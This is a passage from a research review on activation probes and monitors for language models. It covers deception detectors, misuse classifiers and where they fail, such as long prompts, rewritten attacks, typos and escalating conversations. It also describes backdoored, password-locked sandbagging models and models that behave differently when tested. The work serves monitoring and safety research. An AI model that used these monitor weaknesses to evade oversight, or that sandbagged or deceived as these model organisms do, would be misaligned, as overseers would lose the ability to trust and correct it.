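Another control is to run the method on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any meaning the method finds in it is spurious. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished favourable film reviews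 from unfavourable ones far better than chance. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the real model did not do significantly better at any layer. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words go with favourable reviews.

The same comparison can also support a finding. In another model, Pythia-160m, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomised versions by the final layers, so training had contributed to their performance.

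*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and random networks with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The directions a sparse autoencoder learns are called features. To judge whether a feature means anything, researchers have a language model describe the text that activates it, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active in other text. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, so a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

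The scores didn't capture some differences between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect information that the model doesn't use. Testing for this requires intervening on the activations, which is how Marks and Tegmark distinguished between two truth probes with similar accuracy.

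The choice of intervention can change whether a component appears to matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off one node doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal, so a researcher who tried each in turn would conclude that neither matters. But setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network uses that node.

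Even a successful intervention needs to be compared with a baseline. Researchers had treated the ability to edit a model's knowledge through sparse autoencoder features as evidence that the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) repeated the editing test with autoencoders whose key parts were fixed at random values or kept close to those values. These autoencoders scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

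The remaining check is to test the method on a case where the answer is known. In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain what a method should find, so a plausible wrong answer can go unnoticed. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, some much rarer than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally pass as a good result, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%.

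The usual way to check a method on language models is to train in a known flaw and see whether the method detects it. Hua and colleagues, whose work Devbunova cites, trained a model to behave differently during tests and found a direction in its activations whose removal suppressed the difference. A model can therefore have a usable internal sign of being tested, although Devbunova's own experiment might suggest that models hold no such sign beyond the format of the question. Ordinary models may not have the same sign, since this model got it through special training.

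### The missing ground truth

All these checks assume that someone can label the examples. A person can usually label a harmful request by reading it. Deception is harder to label because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can observe directly.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, focuses on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. A stick insect deceives birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, with no idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about another player's mind. A language model's behaviour could fit any of these descriptions. For instance, researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever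 a trigger phrase appears, and such a model may be reacting by reflex, without a plan.

Role-play makes the labels even less clear. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, as the scenario encouraged, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though the model may have thought it was writing fiction.

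In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which makes it unlikely that it meant to fool the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, its statement "I am Qwen" was honest. But a study that compared this statement with the identity Gemini gave in another conversation would have recorded it as a lie.

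Researchers can partly identify deception by labelling a case as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This works well in those cases, but it counts all unstated deception as honest. A study that relies on these labels can't tell whether a method detects deception or only talk about deception, and unstated deception is what makes internal methods attractive. Researchers can also aim at a simpler target, statements that the model believes to be false, but they still need to know what it believes. Or they can vary what the model has reason to believe and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Smith and colleagues think all three approaches are worth using but none is sufficient.

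A deception monitor's false-positive rate is much easier to estimate than its detection rate. As long as nearly all ordinary traffic is honest, a developer can estimate the false-positive rate from that traffic without labelling any beliefs. To show that the monitor catches 90 deceptive cases in 100, the developer needs 100 cases known to be deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have them.

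## Do probes still work on inputs unlike their training data?

Probes for misuse give the clearest tests of how probes handle unfamiliar inputs, because harmful requests are easy to label. The results vary widely. Some probes trained on short prompts detect attacks hidden in a million tokens of code, while others score above 98% on one collection of harmful requests and detect almost none of another. Much of the difference comes from how a probe combines evidence from many tokens and how varied its training data are.

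### Google DeepMind's test

Kramár and colleagues built a monitor to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because they resemble the legitimate work of people who defend computer systems. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests that security experts had collected and labelled, 1,206 ordinary prompts, and 41 conversations that began harmlessly and escalated into an attack. The researchers set each probe's threshold on a validation set of other short prompts, then tested the probes on nine datasets.

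Four of the nine were harmless: ordinary short prompts, ordinary prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, legitimate security questions (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), and long conversations about security that never turn malicious. The other five contained attacks: short requests, requests inside very long prompts, escalating conversations, requests combined with publicly known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary short prompts used for training came from one Google product, while those used for testing were coding requests from another.

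The team made the long prompts by surrounding a request with open-source code. An attack could come at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

The team trained on short prompts because training on long ones was 22 times as expensive. A million-token prompt produces a million activations, and a full set of these doesn't fit in the memory of the chips that do the training, so software has to keep moving the data in and out. The team also wanted to try thousands of probe designs, and each one would have added the same extra cost. They looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

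The thresholds were chosen by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question at 2.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe can score every token, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. Call the activations of a prompt's $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The simplest rule is the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

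An exponential moving average keeps a running score in which the newest token has half the weight. The result is the highest value the running score reaches:

$$e_j = 0.5\,(w\cdot x_j) + 0.5\,e_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j e_j.$$

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector $y_j$. An attention probe then learns one direction, $v$, that scores the tokens and another, $q$, that sets how much each token counts:

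$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{j} a_j\,(v\cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot y_j}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot y_i}}.$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1. In practice the probe has several such pairs of directions, called heads, and adds up their results. MultiMax, which the DeepMind team introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head $h$:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h} \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

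For most of their later experiments, the team chose the maximum of rolling means. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Suppose a prompt contains a ten-token request for help with an attack. Each token in the request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt with a total above 0. The attention probe gives each token in the request about 55 times ($e^4$) the weight of an ordinary token. The last column shows a harmless 1,000-token prompt in which one token scores 3.

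| Rule | Passage in 20 tokens | Passage in 1,000 tokens | Passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Attention | 4.9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest token | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Rolling mean of ten | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The mean misses the passage once the prompt reaches 60 tokens. Attention detects it until about 2,700 tokens, when the many ordinary tokens outweigh it. Taking the highest token score detects the passage at any length, but it also flags the harmless prompt, and each extra token adds another chance of a stray high score. The rolling mean gets all four right because it averages a stray high score with those of nine ordinary neighbours.

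### Error rates by type of shift

The real probes behaved much like the example. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each monitor flagged and the share of attacks it missed. All the probes were trained on short prompts except the one marked otherwise.

| Monitor | Flagged: ordinary short | Flagged: ordinary long | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: escalating | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: rewritten |
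|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
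| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The mean probe did slightly better than MultiMax on short attacks, but it missed 99% of long ones, while MultiMax missed 0.4%. A developer who tested only on short attacks would not have seen this gap. The maximum of rolling means came close to the attention probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold cost. But it still flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. When attacks are rare, that is far too many for a monitor that blocks users automatically.

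No probe design was best on every kind of input. Of the probes in the table, the moving average missed the fewest escalating and rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless long conversations about security.

The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation set. This helped a little, but changing the design helped over ten times as much. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It produced something close to MultiMax by itself, and its best design performed statistically indistinguishably from the maximum of rolling means. The search used some long prompts to compare candidates, so its result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short prompts. The new designs mainly help when prompt length changes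 between training and testing. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source, plain attention probes did about as well as anything else.

Three shifts remained unsolved, including escalating conversations and jailbreaks. The selected probe missed 26% of escalating conversations, even though its training data included 41 such conversations. It missed only 2.4% of requests combined with known jailbreaks, perhaps because the jailbreak text itself looks suspicious, but Kramár and colleagues still consider every method far from secure against jailbreaks.

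The rewritten attacks got through most often, with 42% getting past the probe and 21% getting past Flash. Rewriting might have made some requests harmless, so an attack counted only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. Letting the attacking model learn from its failures over ten attempts worked no better than ten fresh attempts.

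### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The two-threshold DeepMind system described earlier is a cascade, meaning a series of monitors of increasing cost. Its error was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, although the share is nearer 3% in an appendix to the paper. Even a cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash beat it.

Sending more cases to Flash eventually raised the error again, because Flash got some cases wrong that the probe had got right. The wide error bars make any ranking of these settings tentative. The best setting uses fixed thresholds and no randomness, which suits a security system because an attacker facing a monitor that checks at random could keep resending a request until one got through.

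The results informed Google's deployment of cyberattack probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers one type of misuse, uses activations from one layer, and monitors only user inputs.

### Anthropic's probes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors the model's answer as well as the request. A disguised request can still lead to a recognisably harmful answer, which a monitor of requests alone cannot catch.

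Anthropic's probe is linear, but it reads every layer at once. The researchers found that using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. During training, the probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each token $t$. The training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

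where $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the usual penalty in logistic regression. The weights $w_t$ deal with a mismatch between the labels and the task. A label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge the conversation as the model writes it. Two conversations may start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. An ordinary penalty would push the probe towards 50% on that shared paragraph. The weighted penalty nearly ignores places where the probe sees no harm, so it can rate the paragraph as harmless, and it punishes any confident false alarm heavily.

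Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations by red-teamers, people paid to find ways around the safeguards, whose work was not in the training data. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes much more compute to run. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The two also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

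Anthropic then ran the full cascade on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, using 3.5% as much compute as the company's previous classifiers. In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in the previous system in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is uncertain because it is based on only one weakness. The red-teaming also tested the whole cascade, so it doesn't show how the probe would have performed without the text classifier.

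### High-stakes conversations

Both companies had a great deal of data about the misuse they wanted to catch. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) started with much less. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they tried to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as when it gives medical or investment advice. They trained the probes entirely on examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six existing datasets, including doctors' notes, mental health conversations and requests to use software tools.

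The best probes, on Llama 3.3 70B, had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters used as text monitors, while using roughly a millionth of the compute. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and that probes are better suited to the first stage of a cascade.

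The best ways of combining tokens also differed from those in the Gemini study. Mean and attention probes did well, while taking the highest token score did well mainly on one set of medical conversations. The stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, but a request for help with an attack can be in a single sentence, so a developer has to know where the evidence is likely to be before choosing how to combine tokens. Dilution was still a problem, because a harmful request got a lower score when it was attached to a harmless one about planning a holiday.

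Individual words caused other failures. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency" exit, but did not flag the same question without that word. It also sometimes missed serious content when the text was humorous.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may partly have learned its criteria for high stakes, although its labels mostly matched human ones.

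### What more varied training data adds

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a good design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their clearest evidence is the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3% when also trained on long ones.

How much a probe benefits from varied training data depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could lead to someone's injury, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The training data were synthetic conversations, with four to six kinds of conversation for each concept. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, probes for all three concepts made half of their eventual improvement within about 7 to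 11 examples.

How well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on other kinds depended on the concept. The AUROC on the other kinds was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction following. With real conversations instead of synthetic ones, these figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. More examples of one kind may therefore be enough for high-stakes situations, but developers need examples of nearly every kind for instruction following. They can run this check on their own synthetic data before they see any real traffic.

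Wang and colleagues tested probes that were each trained on just one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, and that read only the last token at the last layer. On held-out examples from the same two sets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, it was between 0% and 43% in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

To find out what such probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these harmless requests correctly. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

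These failures are real, but the 0% accuracy may overstate how much information was missing. The unfamiliar sets contained only harmful requests, so accuracy was the share that scored above a fixed threshold. A probe could have scored all of them below that threshold and still ranked them above harmless requests.

Developers can also change what the probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes for malicious requests on most of 13 benchmarks and tested them on the one left out. They followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, read the activations there, and then discarded the added text so that it couldn't affect the reply. AUROC rose by nearly 4 points on Llama and about 3 on Gemma, but barely changed on Qwen, where it was already near the maximum. Asking the model to sort inputs into undefined classes "A" and "B" helped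 about as much as asking it to sort them into malicious and benign. The request to classify seems to make the activations for malicious inputs from different sources more similar. Some added instruction also helped attention and MultiMax probes, though the best one varied.

### Small changes in the text

A probe can fail on changes to its input that barely affect what a person would understand. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message before a probe on Llama 3.1 8B read its final token. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4% without the errors. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

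The loss occurred because a typing error sharply changed the activation at that token, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to under one percentage point. Errors in every second word were harder to average away, and one probe that read the whole message lost 17 points. AUROC fell much further on datasets left out of training than it did with typing errors, so unfamiliar subject matter remains the bigger problem.

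Other small changes did little harm to probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that changing the numerical precision, or the number of prompts processed together, altered fewer than one in a thousand of the probes' verdicts on prompts. These changes could also lead a model to word its replies differently, and almost all the changed verdicts on replies came from replies whose wording had changed.

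Probes can also work in a language they weren't trained on. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect when an agent has read instructions planted in its material. Probes trained only in English worked well in Chinese, and vice versa. The Chinese test was a structural copy of the English one, so only the language changed.

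### A probe that kept its advantage

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested a probe for a different purpose, detecting a model's wrong answers. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds filler, and asks which action goes with one of the nouns. Models often answer wrongly even when a probe can read the correct pairing from their activations. The detector compares the probe's answer with the model's. Its score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and the negative of that confidence if they disagree, so a low score suggests an error.

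The researchers then froze the probe and changed one thing at a time: the nouns and actions, the style of the filler, or the amount of filler. On six models, the detector had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence under all three changes. Its advantage averaged 0.10, only slightly less than the 0.12 it averaged on the same models without any change. When two things changed at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and the detector did worse than the model's own confidence on OLMoE, where its advantage had been smallest to begin with.

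This setting is much easier than monitoring real conversations because the task is artificial, the answer is a single word, and nobody is trying to fool the probe. The comparison also measures the gap between two detectors, which can stay wide even if both get worse. A simpler signal, the spread of the model's probabilities across possible answers, did nearly as well as the probe across 16 models when there was no shift.

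### What the successes and failures have in common

Probes mostly kept working when their training data already varied in the same way as the test data, or when the design made the change irrelevant. Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new word pairings for every prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. McKenzie and colleagues varied the language, length, tone and style of their training examples, and found that probes trained on one variety worked on the others. A rolling mean scores a ten-token passage the same way in a short prompt and a long one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, harmful and harmless requests also differed in phrasing, and the training data didn't penalise a probe for relying on that difference.

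This helps developers address changes they can foresee. Attackers look for changes that developers didn't foresee, which is probably why rewritten attacks remained difficult to detect after the length problem was largely solved. Anthropic got its better result against determined testers with a system that also checked the answers and used a text classifier to back up the probe.

Detection at a strict threshold was also more fragile than ranking, both with typing errors and in high-stakes conversations. This is a reason to use probes to choose which cases to examine more closely, as both companies' cascades do. It also means developers have to keep testing probes on labelled examples of new inputs, which are much harder to get for lying than for harmful requests.

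## Do probes for lying and cheating detect the behaviour itself?

Lies are hard to confirm, so researchers have to stage most of their examples. Many probes trained on staged lies detected something that merely accompanied the lying, such as an instruction to lie. Newer probes for cheating and unauthorised actions do better, but a monitor that reads the agent's text often does about as well.

### What a probe can learn in place of lying

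The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built its best-known deception probe this way. A model read the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and the probe learned to tell the two sets of activations apart. Because the statements are the same in both sets, the probe can't succeed by recognising their topic. But every example in one set follows an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe that detects only that instruction would get a perfect score in training. When a model lies without being told to, its prompt contains no such instruction for the probe to detect.

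A probe may also learn other features that correlate with lying in its training data. A probe trained on true and false statements may detect falsity whether or not the model intends to deceive, and models also write false statements in fiction, jokes and lists of common myths. If the lies are more emphatic than the honest answers, or cover different subjects, the probe may learn tone or topic. Developers also train models to be honest, so models usually assign a higher probability to true answers, and a probe may learn to detect improbable answers.

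In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested which stand-ins for lying eight earlier probes rely on. They collected 8,916 answers to yes-or-no questions from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. Half came from the models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and half from the same models answering truthfully as ordinary assistants. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, whatever its character believes.

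In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by noticing the character's prompt. In another, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a suspected stand-in:

- Likelihood: worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- Persona belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
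- Compliance: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but disobedient, with "[11]".

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
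| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe scored nearly every obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one, so its honesty score was measuring obedience.

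The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, and the improvement comes from its training data. These consist of true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In those questions the obedient, probable answer is false, so training corrects a probe that relies on obedience or probability. The new probe's perfect scores on two of the three special tests are therefore unsurprising. The result with characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. That result also held on the two Gemma models, where the new probe never scored below 0.900.

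There are probably other stand-ins that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Even the new probe detects statements that contradict the model's usual answers, not an intent to deceive, so it should also flag a model that is openly acting a part. Von Klinski and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a false claim can do a user the same harm whether or not the model means to deceive.

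### Why the examples are staged

A probe needs hundreds of labelled examples, but researchers have very few confirmed cases of a model lying to further its own aims. They therefore create examples by ordering a model to lie, putting it under pressure, or training it to keep a secret. A model trained to have a known flaw is called a model organism.

Putting models under pressure produces more natural lies, but makes it harder to be sure which answers are lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 then reviewed the examples with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many answers that seemed to give in to the user's opinion had changed at random.

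Models trained to keep a secret pose a different problem, because a model that has learned to deny something may come to believe the denial or may produce it by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, that the labelling problem described earlier is also circular, because to show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect.

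### Apollo's probes and Liars' Bench

Apollo published its deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B in February 2025. It averaged a probe's score over every token of a reply and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies. The tests included role-play and insider trading, in which, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes, the model deceives spontaneously. Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies, whereas a probe that detected only an order to lie would have done badly.

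However, the 96% was too high. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that Apollo's released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across conversations, although the monitor classifies whole replies. When they set the threshold on whole replies, the share caught in the role-play test fell to 73.2%. Apollo had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, changed this figure a lot.

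Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., November 2025) tested detectors on several kinds of lie. Some of its models lie because of their prompts. Others are model organisms, built on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. One kind assumes that the user is a particular gender but denies this when asked. Another does badly on reading questions whenever the prompt contains one of a family of trigger phrases.

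Apollo's probes and a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions both had a balanced accuracy near 0.5, the score for guessing, in many of these settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified.

Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark, Liars' Bench. In one setting, a model answers questions about dangerous subjects correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels, and it disagreed with 34% of those marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also objects to the benchmark's definition of deception. The definition includes a reply that announces it will give a deceptive answer and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg, although this would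 not fool anyone.

Cooney and colleagues tried to build a fairer test by training 13 model organisms on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning models and keeping only the runs in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. In one example, the organism reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but denies any knowledge of the user's gender when asked.

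Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie mostly failed on these models, which were trained to lie. The median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of the unrelated-questions classifier fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A probe developed by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82 by reading the models' reasoning and replies, but the researchers had selected for lies that were visible in the reasoning.

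The two probes failed for different reasons. When a model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the gender secret, Apollo's probe still scored 0.50, so it doesn't work on this style of lying. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training the model had probably weakened it. Part of the loss also came from the choice of threshold, since Apollo's probe kept an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies.

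Hopkins and colleagues found the same difficulty when they trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training transferred best between lies that looked alike. Training on one false claim of inability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

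### Sandbagging or honest failure

A model can sandbag without saying anything false, since it only has to underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had 160 hours of work to decide which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar did this on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three models were harmless but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

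The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Reading transcripts had misled the team because Cedar's mistakes looked exactly like those of a weaker model.

The team had also trained probes like Apollo's, and these were clearly higher on Cedar than on any other model, across many tasks. Analysis after the game showed that the scores were lower when the password restored Cedar's full ability. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and it had reasons:

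- Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, which was harmless, and on Oak.
- Maple scored high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger set, which the team didn't try during the game.
- At noughts and crosses, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.
- On Oak, scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it.

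After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging itself. These did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

Oak may have had nothing for a deception probe to find, because a model that has learned to copy a weaker one may have no internal sign that it is holding back. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their organisms may lack this self-understanding. A model that planned its underperformance might be easier to detect. However, a determined developer could train a model against probes, which the red team was not allowed to do.

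In a second phase, the blue team could train the models and did a little better, getting two out of five right. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' performance on a task, but sometimes improved the harmless models too.

### Recognising a test

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues looked for signs that Llama 3.3 70B distinguishes tests from real use. To build their preferred probe, they asked the model whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, supplied "yes" or "no" as its answer, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes".

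On a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. A classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584, one based on the number of special characters scored 0.598, and a probe trained on plain yes-or-no answers scored 0.682. The researchers chose the layer and the threshold on the same benchmark, so 0.816 probably slightly overestimates the probe's performance.

They then ran the probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It labelled all the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of the AI Liar prompts.

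It is less clear that the model itself regarded these prompts as tests. The probe also labelled some real users' mathematics questions as tests because they resembled benchmark questions, and the prompts it labelled as tests often had more structured formatting. The probe may therefore have been detecting the style of the prompts. Devbunova's later experiment, in which a probe for test recognition had learned to detect layout, makes this more plausible.

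In the insider-trading and sandbagging collections, conversations with deceptive actions tended to look more like tests than honest ones did, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues consider preliminary. A deception probe could therefore do well on such data partly by detecting that the scene looks staged.

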